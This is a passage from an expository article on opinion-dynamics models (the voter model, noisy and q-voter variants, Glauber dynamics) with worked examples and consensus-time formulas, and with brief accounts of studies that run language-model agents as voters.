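# Opinion-dynamics models of social influence and their limits as models of human and AI group decisions

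## What an opinion-dynamics model is

Opinion dynamics is the study of how opinions in a group change as its members respond to one another. A model consists of agents, each holding an opinion, and a fixed rule by which each agent revises its opinion in response to the opinions it sees. An agent may represent a voter, a committee member, a robot in a swarm or a language model answering prompts. The modeller chooses the starting opinions, applies the rule repeatedly and observes whether the group comes to agree, splits into camps or never settles. Physicists, mathematicians, sociologists, economists and computer scientists build such models mainly because the group's behaviour is often hard to predict from the rule.

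### The parts of a model

Every model of this kind specifies an opinion, an update rule, a network and a schedule.

The simplest opinion is a yes or a no, which modellers usually code as +1 and −1. The mean opinion m, which physicists call magnetisation, is the average over the group. If seven agents out of ten favour an option and three oppose it, m = (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4. A value of +1 or −1 means unanimity, and 0 means an even split. *Opinion dynamics*, a review of the field by Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026), lists many other formats, including yes, no and abstain; the five-point scale of agreement common in questionnaires; the 0 to 10 scale of the European Social Survey; and any number between 0 and 1. The choice of format limits which outcomes a model can produce, because agents with only two possible opinions cannot compromise.

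The update rule determines an agent's next opinion from its own opinion and those it sees. In the three best-known families of rules, an agent copies another agent, follows the majority with some randomness, or moves part of the way towards opinions that are not too far from its own. Other rules push agents apart. A single change of mind seldom shows which rule produced it, because rules that differ in other cases can produce the same change. For example, someone mildly opposed to a proposal may become less opposed after hearing an argument in favour. Starnini and colleagues point out that this person may have moved towards the speaker's position or simply shifted in the direction of the argument, as a convinced supporter would also have done.

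The network specifies who hears whom. In the simplest network, everybody hears everybody, which makes the mathematics tractable because each agent responds to nearly the same group average. Physicists also adopted regular grids from the study of magnets. In real social networks, by contrast, a few people have very many contacts, and on many platforms influence runs one way, from an account to its followers.

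The schedule determines when agents update. In asynchronous updating, the program picks one agent at a time, often at random, and applies the rule to it. Modellers usually count each update as 1/N of a unit of time in a group of N agents, so that each agent updates once per unit on average. In synchronous updating, all agents update at once, each responding to the others' previous opinions.

### A group of four, worked by hand

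Suppose four agents, A, B, C and D, sit in a ring, and each hears only its two neighbours. Each agent adopts the majority opinion of its neighbours, or keeps its own if they are tied. The opinions initially alternate around the ring. One possible run, with one agent updating at a time, goes as follows.

| Step | Agent updating | What it hears | A | B | C | D | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
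| 0 | none | | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | A | −1 and −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 2 | B | −1 and +1, a tie | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 3 | C | −1 and −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

After the third step nobody has a reason to change again. The group has agreed on −1, although it began evenly divided and the rule favours neither opinion. If B had updated first, B would have switched to +1, D would have done the same on its turn, and the group would have agreed on +1. The group was certain to agree, but the opinion it settled on depended on who happened to update first.

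If all four agents now update at once, each has two neighbours who both disagree with it, so all four switch and the ring alternates again with the signs reversed. At the next step they all switch back. This cycle repeats forever, so the mean opinion stays at 0 even though every agent conforms at every step.

The starting arrangement of opinions also matters. If A and B start at +1 and C and D at −1, every agent has one neighbour at +1 and one at −1, so every vote is a tie and nobody moves under either schedule. The division lasts even though the rule includes no hostility or resistance to persuasion. If all four agents hear each other and update one at a time, the division disappears. The first agent to update hears one agent who agrees with it and two who disagree, so it switches. Its former ally is then alone against three and switches when its turn comes. A modeller therefore can't predict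 agreement from an update rule without also specifying a network, a schedule and a starting point.

### Consensus, fragmentation and polarisation

Consensus is the state in which all agents hold the same opinion, whether or not it is correct. Fragmentation is a lasting state with several separate groups of opinion, and polarisation is a lasting division into two opposed camps.

Researchers often treat the last two as degrees of one thing, and a pair of measures in Starnini and colleagues' review shows why that is a mistake. For fragmentation they borrow a formula that political scientists use to count parties. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the group holding each opinion, the effective number of opinions is 1/(p₁² + p₂² + …). It equals 3 for three groups of the same size and falls towards 1 as one group absorbs the rest. For polarisation they give the standard deviation of the opinions,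 multiplied by two and divided by the length of the scale. This quantity is 0 when all agents agree, and 1 when half of them sit at each end. Take twelve agents on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Distribution | Effective number of opinions | Normalised standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Four agents each at 2, 5 and 8 | 3 | 0.49 |
| Six agents at 0 and six at 10 | 2 | 1 |

The first group is more fragmented, but the second is more polarised. Ranking them by the number of camps alone gives the opposite order from ranking them by the spread of opinions alone.

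The measures can also disagree about consensus. Starnini and colleagues compare a population in which 85% oppose a measure and 15% support it with one in which 80% are neutral and 10% stand on each side. The effective number of opinions is about 1.3 in the first population and 1.5 in the second, so by that count the first is closer to consensus. The normalised standard deviation is 0.71 in the first and 0.45 in the second, so by that measure the second is closer. Both results are valid, and they differ because only the standard deviation takes into account how far apart the opinions are.

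The meanings of "polarisation" and "fragmentation" also vary in the literature. In their review *Statistical physics of social dynamics*, Castellano, Fortunato and Loreto (2007) define the terms by how many opinions remain when many are possible: exactly two for polarisation and more than two for fragmentation. On that definition, a group split between 4 and 6 on a ten-point scale is polarised, although its normalised standard deviation is only 0.2. Psychologists use "group polarisation" to mean the tendency of a discussion group to move together towards a more extreme view, which can end in perfect consensus.

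### Language models as agents

A language model is a program that continues the text it receives. To turn it into an agent, a researcher writes a prompt that lists the other agents' opinions and asks for the model's own, records the answer as that agent's new opinion, and repeats. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, did this with models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families. Their program began with equal numbers of agents on each side and picked one at random. It showed that agent a list of all the others, under random names such as "X7v", with their current opinions, and asked which opinion the agent wanted to support. The program then picked another agent, and continued until all agreed or time ran out. The list omitted the agent's own opinion and the agents had no memory, so an agent's previous answer did not directly affect its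 next one. The two options were arbitrary letters, because the models strongly preferred "Yes" to "No" whatever the others had chosen. The study appeared in Science Advances in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's press release *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus* (2026).

*When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025) contrasts the agents in older models, which follow a simple function written by the modeller, with language-model agents, which receive a description of their social situation in ordinary words. Because nobody wrote a language-model agent's rule for updating its opinion, researchers have to measure the rule by showing the model groups of varying composition and counting its answers. The result may change with the wording of the prompt or the size of the group.

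These studies also differ in schedule and task. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) had language-model agents propose numbers to one another. Every agent received every other agent's proposal, and all updated at once. Agreement was unreliable even when no agent was trying to obstruct it, and less reliable in larger groups. De Marzo and colleagues had agents choose between two letters, one agent at a time, and with some models, groups of fifty agreed in every run. The two set-ups differ in too many ways to attribute the contrast to any one difference.

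Researchers run groups of language-model agents for two reasons, which Starnini and colleagues distinguish. Some use the language models as stand-ins for people, and must then show that they respond to social pressure as people do. Others study groups of AI agents for their own sake, because companies are putting such agents to work together. In the second case, the simulated group is a small example of what the researcher is studying, and the model, in the sense of a simplified account that may be wrong, is the equation the researcher fits to the group's behaviour.

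### Three uses of a model

A model can show that a mechanism is able to produce a pattern. The ring of four, for example, proves that a group can stay split even when every member yields to majorities. Around 1970, the economist Thomas Schelling used a model to show that households that want only about a third of their neighbours to resemble them can still end up in sharply separated districts. Residential segregation alone therefore does not prove strong prejudice, but the model does not establish what caused segregation in any actual city, where prejudice may well have been strong.

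Forecasting a real group's behaviour is harder, and a model used for this should be tested on data that the modeller had not seen when building it. A model may predict one quantity well and another badly. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026) compares language-model agents discussing a subject over a network with DeGroot's model, in which each agent repeatedly takes a weighted average of the opinions it hears. The agents usually reached consensus at about the rate that the theory derives from the network's weights, so the model could have been used to forecast how long the discussion would last. But it would have been misleading about the result. The theory requires the final opinion to be a weighted average of the initial opinions, whereas the opinion the agents settled on depended very little on where they started. It depended on the subject and on leanings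 that the language model already had.

The third use is design, where the modeller programs the rule into machines to make the group behave well. Reina, Zakir and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-inhibition leads to group consensus despite the presence of strongly opinionated minorities*, tested two rules on a swarm of 100 small robots that exchanged infrared messages at a range of about ten centimetres. Under the voter rule, a robot that receives a message adopts the sender's opinion. Under cross-inhibition, a rule first proposed to describe how honeybees choose a nest site, a robot that receives a contrary message becomes undecided, and only an undecided robot adopts the opinion in the next message it receives. The researchers added stubborn robots, which broadcast an opinion and never changed it, in equal numbers on each side. With 20 of them, the voter swarm reached no agreement within an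 hour, while the cross-inhibition swarm agreed quickly and stayed agreed. Four stubborn robots, two on each side, were enough to leave the voter swarm undecided for most of the experiment. With 30, however, the majority in the cross-inhibition swarm changed sides more than once.

Researchers have used the voter model to describe systems from plants to people, and this experiment gives no evidence against that use. A real population with a few immovable partisans on each side may never settle. If so, the instability that makes the model a bad rule for making group decisions would make it a more accurate description of that population. The model therefore has to be tested separately for each use.

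Most of the published work supports only the first use. Castellano and colleagues conceded in 2007 that theorists had justified a large number of models by "vague plausibility arguments", with very little attention to measurement. Nearly two decades later, Starnini and colleagues have far more data to review, much of it from social media, but they still describe the evidence as sparse compared with the number of models.

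### Origins

Opinion-dynamics models began in several disciplines that at first took little notice of one another. The idea that people average the opinions around them goes back to the psychologist John French, who published a formal theory of social power in 1956. The mathematician Frank Harary worked out in 1959 when French's groups become unanimous, and the statistician Morris DeGroot stated the model in its general form in 1974. A later paper that builds on French, *A formal theory of social power*, derives each member's weight and the probability of consensus from the pattern of influence in a population. Physicists came to the subject from the study of magnets, in which atoms tend to align with one another. Wolfgang Weidlich applied the methods of statistical physics to social behaviour in 1971, and Serge Galam and colleagues followed in 1982. The model of pure copying came from probability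 theory. Peter Clifford and Aidan Sudbury described it in 1973 as a war between two nations that take territory from each other site by site, and Richard Holley and Thomas Liggett studied the same process in 1975 under its current name, the voter model.

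## Opinion change as copying: the voter model

The simplest account of social influence is that people copy one another. Castellano, Muñoz and Pastor-Satorras (2009), in *The non-linear q-voter model*, describe the situation they have in mind: a person faces two options that seem equally good and settles the matter by doing what some acquaintance does. The voter model treats all opinion change this way. Its update rule has two steps:

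1. Pick an agent at random.
2. Pick one of its neighbours at random, and let the agent take that neighbour's opinion.

If the two agents already agree, nothing changes. Agents have no memory and no preferences, and *Reality Inspired Voter Models* (Redner, 2018) describes them as having "no self-confidence". Neither opinion is right or wrong, and there are no news media. *Polarization and Consensus in a Voter Model under Time-Fluctuating Influences* (Mobilia, 2023) lists these features as oversimplifications, along with the assumption that all agents are identical. Physicists use the model anyway, largely because they can solve it exactly and then see what each added realistic feature changes.

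When its turn comes, an agent with ten neighbours switches opinion with probability 0.3 if three of them disagree with it, and 0.6 if six do. This proportionality distinguishes copying from majority following, the subject of the next section, under which the agent would keep its opinion in the first case and switch in the second. The rule also covers more than literal imitation. An agent that listened to all ten neighbours and switched with a probability equal to the share who disagreed would behave identically to one that copied a neighbour at random, so no one could tell the two apart from a record of opinions.

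Suppose the ring of four agents from the previous section starts with two neighbouring agents at yes and the other two at no. Under majority following, none of them ever changes its opinion. Under copying, each agent starts with one neighbour who disagrees, and the first agent to update copies that neighbour half the time. As updates continue, the number of yes agents moves up or down by one, with equal probability, until it reaches zero or four. Reaching agreement takes eight updates on average, or two per agent.

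### The chance that an opinion wins

In a regular network, every agent has the same number of neighbours, k. For any link between a yes agent and a no agent, the probability that the next update makes the first copy the second is 1/N × 1/k, and the probability that the second copies the first is the same. Since this holds for every such link, the expected change in the number of yes agents is zero. The share of yes agents is therefore a martingale, a random quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. The share can move far from its starting value in a single run, but its average over many runs stays fixed.

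A finite connected group that updates one agent at a time must eventually agree. From any mixed state, some sequence of copies leads to unanimity, and no agent can leave unanimity, because nobody is left to copy a different opinion from. (Simultaneous updating can prevent this, as in the alternating ring of four.)

These two facts determine each opinion's odds of winning. Let x be the initial share of yes and P the probability that yes wins. At the end the share is 1 with probability P and 0 otherwise, so its average is P. Since the average never changed, P = x. An opinion held by 70 agents out of 100 wins with probability 0.7, and a lone dissenter has a one in a hundred chance of converting everyone else. The Moran model in genetics describes the same process, in which a gene variant with no advantage spreads through a population or dies out by chance. *Voter model on heterogeneous directed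 networks* (2025) notes that the share of an opinion in a large, fully connected group follows the same equation as the share of such a variant.

### The time to consensus

On a complete network, where everybody hears everybody, the mean time to consensus also has a simple formula. Sood, Antal and Redner (2007), in *Voter Models on Heterogeneous Networks*, derive it by looking one update ahead. Let T(x) be the mean time to consensus from a share x of yes, counted in updates per agent. The share rises by 1/N if the agent whose turn it is says no and copies a yes, which happens with probability x(1 − x). It falls by 1/N with the same probability, and otherwise stays where it is. Each update takes 1/N of a unit of time, so

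T(x) = 1/N + x(1 − x) T(x + 1/N) + x(1 − x) T(x − 1/N) + [1 − 2x(1 − x)] T(x).

Moving the T(x) terms together gives

x(1 − x) [T(x + 1/N) − 2T(x) + T(x − 1/N)] = −1/N.

In a large group the square bracket is close to the second derivative of T divided by N², so T″(x) = −N / [x(1 − x)]. A group that starts unanimous needs no time, which means that T(0) = T(1) = 0. The solution is

T(x) = −N [x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x)].

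For 100 agents with 70 saying yes, the bracket is −0.25 − 0.36 = −0.61, so consensus takes about 61 updates per agent, or about 6,100 in total. Sood and colleagues also calculate the mean time to consensus separately for runs that end in yes and runs that end in no. Their formulas give the following values for a group of 100.

| Initial yes agents | Probability that yes wins | Mean time to consensus | Mean time if yes wins | Mean time if no wins |
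|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 69 | 69 | 69 |
| 70 | 0.7 | 61 | 52 | 83 |
| 90 | 0.9 | 33 | 26 | 95 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 6 | 5 | 99 |

Upsets are slow because the minority has further to go, and nothing but luck carries it there.

The time to reach consensus is proportional to the size of the group. An evenly divided population of a million needs about 693,000 updates per agent. If everyone reconsidered once a day, consensus would take about 1,900 years. Knowing that a group of this size will eventually agree is therefore little help in predicting what anyone would observe.

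### Tracing opinions back to their sources

Probabilists obtained many of their results by tracing opinions backwards in time. Suppose agent A says yes today. At its last update A copied a neighbour B, who had earlier copied C, and so on back to an agent who held that opinion at the start. This trail jumps from each agent to a random neighbour at random times, so it is a random walk on the network. The trails from A and another agent D move independently until they meet at the same agent. From there they coincide because both opinions came through that agent, so A and D must agree today.

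In a finite connected group, all the trails merge if followed far enough back, so everybody's opinion descends from a single agent. On a regular network each agent is equally likely to be that source, so the probability that yes wins is the share of agents who said yes at the start, which matches the earlier result. The same reasoning shows that when there are more than two opinions, each wins with a probability equal to its initial share. Tracing opinions backward also explains why the consensus time grows with N on a complete network. Any two trails have a probability of about 2/N of meeting per unit of time, so the last two take about N/2 units on average to merge. According to Starnini and colleagues, a group that starts with a great many opinions takes only 1/ln 2, or about 1.44, times as long to reach consensus as a group evenly split between two.

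On an infinite grid, whether two trails are certain to meet depends on the number of dimensions. In 1921 George Pólya proved that a random walker on a line or a flat grid is certain to return to its starting point, but on a three-dimensional grid it may never return. Later mathematicians calculated that its probability of returning in three dimensions is about 0.34. The separation between two trails is itself a random walk, so the same results determine whether they meet. In one and two dimensions, any two trails eventually meet, and the probability that any two given agents disagree falls towards zero. In three dimensions, the trails of two neighbours have a probability of about 0.66 of never meeting. If the starting opinions were set by coin tosses, trails that never meet lead to different opinions half the time, so about a third of neighbouring pairs disagree however long the process runs,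 and the two opinions coexist.

In two dimensions, the voter model approaches consensus extremely slowly. Castellano and colleagues give the share of neighbouring pairs that disagree after t updates per agent as π/(2 ln t + ln 256) for large t. That is 16% after a thousand updates per agent and 9% after a million. Copying makes the edge of a round patch of one opinion ragged but leaves the patch's expected size unchanged. Under majority following, the patch would shrink steadily because agents on its edge are slightly outnumbered.

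A finite grid always reaches consensus, in a time proportional to N² on a line, N ln N on a flat grid and N in three or more dimensions. These grids don't closely resemble real societies. Redner suggests that the complete network may be a better approximation, since real acquaintance networks contain many long-range ties.

### Well-connected and reluctant agents

The argument for conservation fails when agents have different numbers of neighbours. If a hub with 100 contacts is linked to an agent with two, the hub copies that agent with probability 1/100 on each of its turns, and the agent copies the hub with probability 1/2 on each of its own. The agent therefore copies the hub 50 times as often as the hub copies the agent.

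Sood and Redner (2005), in *Voter Model on Heterogeneous Graphs*, showed that a different average is conserved, in which each agent is weighted by its number of contacts. The probability that yes wins equals the weighted share of agents who say yes at the start. Their extreme case is a star, in which a central agent is linked to all the others and they are linked only to it. The centre has half of all the link ends, so if it alone starts with no, the group settles on no with probability 1/2, however many other agents there are.

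Hubs also speed up agreement. For networks in which an agent's number of contacts is unrelated to its neighbours' numbers, Sood and Redner found that the formula for the complete network gives the consensus time if N is replaced by Nμ₁²/μ₂, where μ₁ is the mean number of contacts and μ₂ is the mean of its square. Suppose 900 agents have 4 contacts each and 100 have 64. Then μ₁ = 10 and μ₂ = 424, and the group of 1,000 agrees as fast as a group of about 236 whose members all have the same number of contacts. If the hubs all start at yes and the others at no, yes has a tenth of the agents but 64% of the weight. Within a few updates per agent, the share of yes falls to about 64% among the hubs and rises to about 64% among the others. After that, both shares wander by chance, as on a complete network, until everyone agrees.

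In many measured networks, the share of agents with k contacts falls roughly as a power of k. For an exponent of 2.5, the theory predicts that the consensus time grows as N to the power 2/3, so a network with 1,000 times as many agents takes only 100 times as long to reach consensus. In Sood and Redner's simulations, the power was between 0.67 and 0.68. Theory and simulation agreed less closely for exponents of 2.3 and 2.7, and Sood and Redner attribute this to the limited size of the simulated networks.

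All of this depends on picking the listener first. If the program instead picks a random speaker, who imposes its opinion on a random neighbour, hubs lose their advantage because they have many neighbours who can overwrite their opinion. Each agent's influence on the outcome is then inversely proportional to its number of contacts, and a lone dissenter at the centre of a star of N agents wins with a probability of about 1/N². The two rules are equivalent on a regular network, where every agent has the same number of contacts. Anyone who applies the model to a real network therefore has to decide whether people mostly seek out opinions or have opinions pressed on them.

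Reluctance to change gives an agent more influence, much as having many contacts does. Redner considers agents that respond to disagreement at different rates and finds that each agent's influence is inversely proportional to its rate. Suppose that 10 agents in a fully connected group of 100 share an opinion and are twenty times slower to change than the rest. Their combined weight is 200, against 90 for everyone else, so their opinion prevails with probability 0.69 even if all the others start out opposed.

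### Stubborn agents

A stubborn agent, which never changes its opinion, is the extreme case of such reluctance. If all the stubborn agents are on one side, that side wins. According to the rate equation in *Breaking coexistence* (2025), on a complete network where a fraction z of the agents are stubborn yes agents and none are stubborn no agents, the no camp loses on average a fraction z of its members per unit of time. One stubborn agent will therefore eventually convert a finite group of N agents, whereas one ordinary agent would succeed with probability 1/N.

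A group with stubborn agents on both sides never reaches consensus. Mobilia, Petersen and Redner (2007) studied this case in *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model* because repeated elections in democracies never end in unanimity. Their main result for the average follows from tracing opinions backward. Each trail stops when it reaches a stubborn agent, because that agent never copied its opinion from anyone. Every opinion in the group therefore eventually comes from a stubborn agent, and the others' initial opinions no longer matter. On a complete network, each stubborn agent is equally likely to be the source, so three at yes and one at no produce a long-run average of 75% yes, whatever the size of the group.

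The share of yes keeps fluctuating around this average. Mobilia and colleagues calculated the size of the fluctuations when each side has the same number of stubborn agents, Z. With Z = 1, every split of the group is equally likely, from nearly all yes to nearly all no. With larger Z, the splits cluster around one half, and the width of the cluster shrinks as 1/√Z. With 50 stubborn agents on each side, the group spends about two thirds of its time between 45% and 55% yes. The size of the population hardly matters, so 50 on each side have nearly the same effect among ten thousand agents as among ten million. The same sensitivity to a few stubborn agents left the voter-rule robot swarm in the previous section undecided with only two stubborn robots on each side.

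### Spontaneous changes of mind

In the noisy voter model, agents sometimes switch for no reason connected with their neighbours. Carro, Toral and San Miguel (2016), in *The noisy voter model on complex networks*, count four fields that arrived at it largely unaware of one another, including the study of chemical reactions on catalysts and that of herding in financial markets, where it goes by the name of the economist Alan Kirman. An agent switches at the rate

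a + h × (share of its neighbours who disagree),

where a sets the rate of spontaneous changes and h the rate of copying.

If n agents on a complete network say yes, the total rate at which the others join them is (N − n)(a + hn/N). This equals (h/N)(N − n)(n + aN/h), the rate for pure copying in a group with aN/h extra agents who always say yes. The same holds for no. Spontaneous switching therefore has the same effect on the totals as aN/h stubborn agents on each side, though this number need not be whole. When aN/h is below 1, the group is usually close to unanimous, but the majority changes sides from time to time. When it is above 1, the group is usually near an even split. At exactly 1, every split is equally likely, as with one stubborn agent on each side. The boundary is therefore a = h/N. Carro and colleagues give this value for a fully connected group, and *Universality of noise-induced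 transitions in nonlinear voter models* (2025) also obtains it for the standard model.

Which behaviour appears depends on the size of the group. Suppose a is one thousandth of h. In a group of 100, aN/h is 0.1, and the group spends long spells in near-agreement on one opinion and then on the other. In a group of 10,000, aN/h is 10, and the share of yes mostly stays between about 39% and 61%. In a group of a million, aN/h is 1,000, and the share seldom strays more than two or three points from one half. Because the boundary between the two behaviours moves towards zero noise as the group grows, physicists call the change a finite-size effect rather than a true phase transition. In simulations of 500 agents by Starnini and colleagues, the group jumps between near-unanimous states at a noise rate of 1/2000 and hovers around an even split at 1/50.

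Networks with hubs tolerate more noise before the majorities dissolve. Carro and colleagues compared three types of network with the same mean of eight contacts, and found that it took more noise to dissolve the majorities as the numbers of contacts became more unequal. Earlier calculations did not show this effect because they included only the size of the network and the mean number of contacts.

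In a large noisy group, the even split is stable, but each agent keeps changing sides. A series of polls that reported only percentages would look the same if half the people had held each opinion for life. Researchers could tell the two cases apart by interviewing the same people repeatedly.

### Requiring several neighbours to agree

Someone who ignores one dissenting acquaintance may give in to several who agree with one another. In the q-voter model of Castellano, Muñoz and Pastor-Satorras, an agent consults q neighbours picked at random and adopts their opinion if they are unanimous. If they are not, it switches anyway with probability ε. When a share d of its neighbours disagrees with it, it switches with probability

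d^q + ε [1 − d^q − (1 − d)^q].

The first term is the chance that all q disagree with it, and the bracket is the chance that they are divided. When q = 1, the bracket is zero and the model reduces to the ordinary voter model.

Suppose q = 2 and ε = 0 in a large, fully connected group with 60% at yes. An agent at no meets two yes neighbours with probability 0.36, and an agent at yes meets two no neighbours with probability 0.16. The flow to yes is 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.144 and the flow to no is 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.096, so the majority grows. Under simple copying, both flows would be 0.24. With q = 2, this systematic drift, rather than chance, drives the group to consensus. The time to consensus grows only as the logarithm of N, and in a large group the initial majority is almost sure to win, compared with a probability of 0.6 under simple copying.

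Raising ε makes agents easier to sway and can reverse the drift. For q = 2, agents join and leave the majority at equal rates when ε = 1/2. Above that value they leave faster than they join, so the group settles near an even split and the time to consensus grows exponentially with N. Redner describes a closely related rule, under which a "vacillating" voter consults up to two neighbours and switches if either disagrees. A population following this rule takes far longer to agree than one whose members must encounter the opposing opinion twice before switching. For q = 4, Castellano, Muñoz and Pastor-Satorras found fast consensus below ε = 3/14 and an even split above ε = 1/4. Between these values, which of the two outcomes the group moves towards depends on the starting opinions. This intermediate range disappeared when they placed the agents on a two-dimensional grid.

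A nonlinear response also changes the effect of noise. *Herding and idiosyncratic choices* (2018) examines agents who occasionally switch opinion spontaneously and otherwise respond to the share of others who disagree, raised to a power α. It reports that for α between 1 and 5, the boundary between majorities and an even split becomes a true phase transition, which persists in arbitrarily large groups. With α below 1 there is no transition. Such a response gives small minorities more influence than simple copying does, and Starnini and colleagues report that stubborn agents on one side then cannot force a consensus, however many there are. The voter model's conclusions about large populations therefore depend on an exactly proportional response, and whether people respond that way is an empirical question.

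### Lasting division

If opinion change consists only of copying, polarisation in a finite connected group is always temporary. The division may outlast any period of observation, but copying does not maintain it or, on a regular network, push the group towards ending it. A lasting division must come from something else, such as stubborn people on both sides, spontaneous changes of mind or a network that has broken into separate parts. The theory does not show which of these operates in a given society. Redner notes that the extended models are not calibrated with social data, and calls them "instructive theoretical games" without such a link. A later section covers attempts to fit them to election results.

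Restricting who copies whom can also make division permanent. In a version with three opinions, which both Redner and Mobilia describe, leftists and rightists ignore each other, while centrists copy and are copied by both. Every interaction either does nothing or brings two agents into agreement, but if the centrists disappear while both leftists and rightists remain, no one can change opinion again. For a large, fully connected group that starts with a third of its members in each camp, Redner's formula gives this outcome a probability of about 54%. The centrists win everyone over with probability 1/3, equal to their initial share, and the leftists and rightists each do so with a probability of only about 6%.

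## Opinion change as conformity under noise: Glauber dynamics

Under copying, an agent whose neighbours split three to one sides with the lone dissenter a quarter of the time. A person who wanted to go along with the majority would side with the dissenter less often. A second account of social influence therefore assumes that agents lean towards the majority around them but sometimes go against it at random. Its mathematics comes from a model of magnets in which each atom is a tiny magnet, or spin, that points up or down. According to Mullick and Sen (2025), in *Sociophysics models inspired by the Ising model*, Wilhelm Lenz formulated the model in 1920 and Ernst Ising solved its simplest case in 1925. Castellano and colleagues point out that the same model can describe agents who follow the majority of those they interact with.

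### Energy as a count of disagreements

Ising's model assigns a number to every possible arrangement of opinions. Physicists call this number the energy. For a group of people it is a score that goes up with disagreement. If sᵢ is the opinion of agent i, coded +1 or −1, the energy is

H = −J Σ sᵢsⱼ − h Σ sᵢ.

The first sum runs over all linked pairs of agents and the second over all agents. Each pair adds −J if its agents agree and +J if they disagree, so J measures the strength of influence across a link. The bias h is an agent's preference for one option regardless of what others say, and a positive h favours +1. (In the noisy voter model, h stood for the rate of copying.) Starnini and colleagues mention the status quo as an option that may be favoured in this way.

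In the ring of four agents, with J = 1 and no bias, unanimity has an energy of −4 because all four links join agents who agree. The energy is 0 with one dissenter or with two neighbouring agents holding each opinion, and +4 when opinions alternate around the ring.

The energy does not determine how opinions change. Roy Glauber added an update rule in 1963. The program picks an agent at random and works out the pull on it, a = JΣs + h, where Σs is the sum of its neighbours' opinions. While everyone else stays put, the agent contributes −a to the energy if it chooses +1, and +a if it chooses −1. Statistical physics gives an arrangement with energy E a weight of e^(−βE). If the agent chooses each option with a probability proportional to its weight, then

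P(+1) = e^(βa) / [e^(βa) + e^(−βa)] = ½[1 + tanh(β(JΣs + h))].

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to +1 and passes through 0 when the pull is 0. The conformity strength β sets how steep the curve is, and so how reliably the agent follows the majority it sees. Physicists call 1/β the temperature. At β = 0 the agent picks either opinion with equal probability, whatever its neighbours think. When β is very large, it always follows the pull and picks at random only if the pull is 0.

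The agent's own current opinion does not appear in the formula, so Glauber agents have no attachment to what they said before. Other rules, such as the Metropolis rule, lead to the same long-run probabilities. A Metropolis agent always switches if switching lowers the energy or leaves it unchanged, and otherwise switches with a probability that shrinks as the increase in energy grows. When its neighbours are evenly divided, it therefore switches every time its turn comes, while a Glauber agent switches half the time. The choice of rule thus matters for describing individual changes of mind.

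### How the rule differs from copying

The following table gives the probability that an agent with four neighbours chooses yes.

| Neighbours at yes | Copying | Glauber, βJ = 0.5, no bias | Glauber without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| 1 | 25% | 12% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 75% | 88% | 100% |
| 4 | 100% | 98% | 100% |

When three of an agent's four neighbours are at yes, Σs is 2, so the Glauber probability of yes at βJ = 0.5 is ½(1 + tanh 1) = 0.88. The Glauber agent is more likely than a copier to follow this three-to-one majority, but it also dissents from unanimous neighbours about once in fifty updates. A noisy Glauber group can therefore always leave unanimity, which is permanent under copying. The group usually settles into a large majority with a few dissenters, though which agents dissent keeps changing.

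The Glauber rule does not reduce to copying on this network at any value of β. A copier never dissents from unanimous neighbours. A Glauber agent behaves this way only without noise, but it then follows a three-to-one majority every time, while a copier follows it 75% of the time. On a line or a ring, the noiseless Glauber rule is the same as copying, as Mullick and Sen note. Each agent there has two neighbours, so under both rules it chooses yes with probability 0, ½ or 1, depending on whether none, one or both of them say yes. The evenly split ring of four, which stayed stuck under majority following, therefore reaches agreement when coin tosses settle ties, as it does under copying.

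### The critical conformity strength

When everybody hears everybody, the pull on each agent depends only on the mean opinion m. Modellers divide J by the number of agents so that the pull does not grow with the group, and set the resulting total to 1. An agent that updates then chooses yes with probability ½[1 + tanh(β(m + h))], so its expected new opinion is tanh(β(m + h)). Before the update, the expected opinion of a randomly picked agent was m. If time is counted in updates per agent, the mean opinion in a large group therefore changes at the rate

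dm/dt = tanh(β(m + h)) − m,

and it stops changing when

m = tanh(β(m + h)).

This is the mean-field equation. It is accurate for large, fully connected groups and approximate for others.

In a group without bias where 60% say yes, m = 0.2. If β = 0.8, 58% of the agents who update choose yes, so the majority shrinks. If β = 1.5, 65% choose yes, so it grows. For small m, tanh(βm) is close to βm, so a slight majority shrinks if β is below the critical value of 1 and grows if β is above it. Under copying, a majority has no tendency to grow or shrink.

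When β is above its critical value of 1, a majority grows until the S-shaped curve flattens out. For β = 1.5, the mean-field equation without bias has solutions at 0 and about ±0.86. The even split at 0 is unstable, so the group ends with about 93% on one side. The table below shows how quickly the majority grows as β rises above 1. Its last column gives the limit on bias derived in the next subsection.

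| Conformity strength β | Long-run m without bias | Share in the majority | Largest bias an opposed majority can withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | 0 | 50% | none |
| 1.05 | ±0.37 | 69% | 0.007 |
| 1.2 | ±0.66 | 83% | 0.05 |
| 1.5 | ±0.86 | 93% | 0.14 |
| 2 | ±0.96 | 98% | 0.27 |

Large groups form a majority quickly. In an evenly divided population of a million, chance alone creates an imbalance of around one in a thousand. With β = 1.5, this imbalance grows by a factor of e every two updates per agent, so it becomes a substantial majority after roughly 14 updates per agent. Copying would take hundreds of thousands of updates per agent to bring the same population to agreement.

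In this model the critical value stays at β = 1 in arbitrarily large groups, so the transition is a true phase transition. In the noisy voter model, by contrast, the amount of noise needed to break up a majority falls towards zero as the group grows. A finite group above the critical value can still change sides by chance, but only if many agents happen to dissent at about the same time. With β = 1.5, the mean wait is a few thousand updates per agent in a group of 50 and about a million in a group of 100, growing about tenfold with every 20 additional agents.

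### Majorities that oppose their members' own bias

Suppose every agent slightly prefers yes, but most of the group currently says no. Conformity pulls each agent towards no, and bias pulls it towards yes. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) derives the largest bias at which the no majority can persist. The paper applies the result to language-model agents, but the derivation holds for any agents that follow the mean-field equation.

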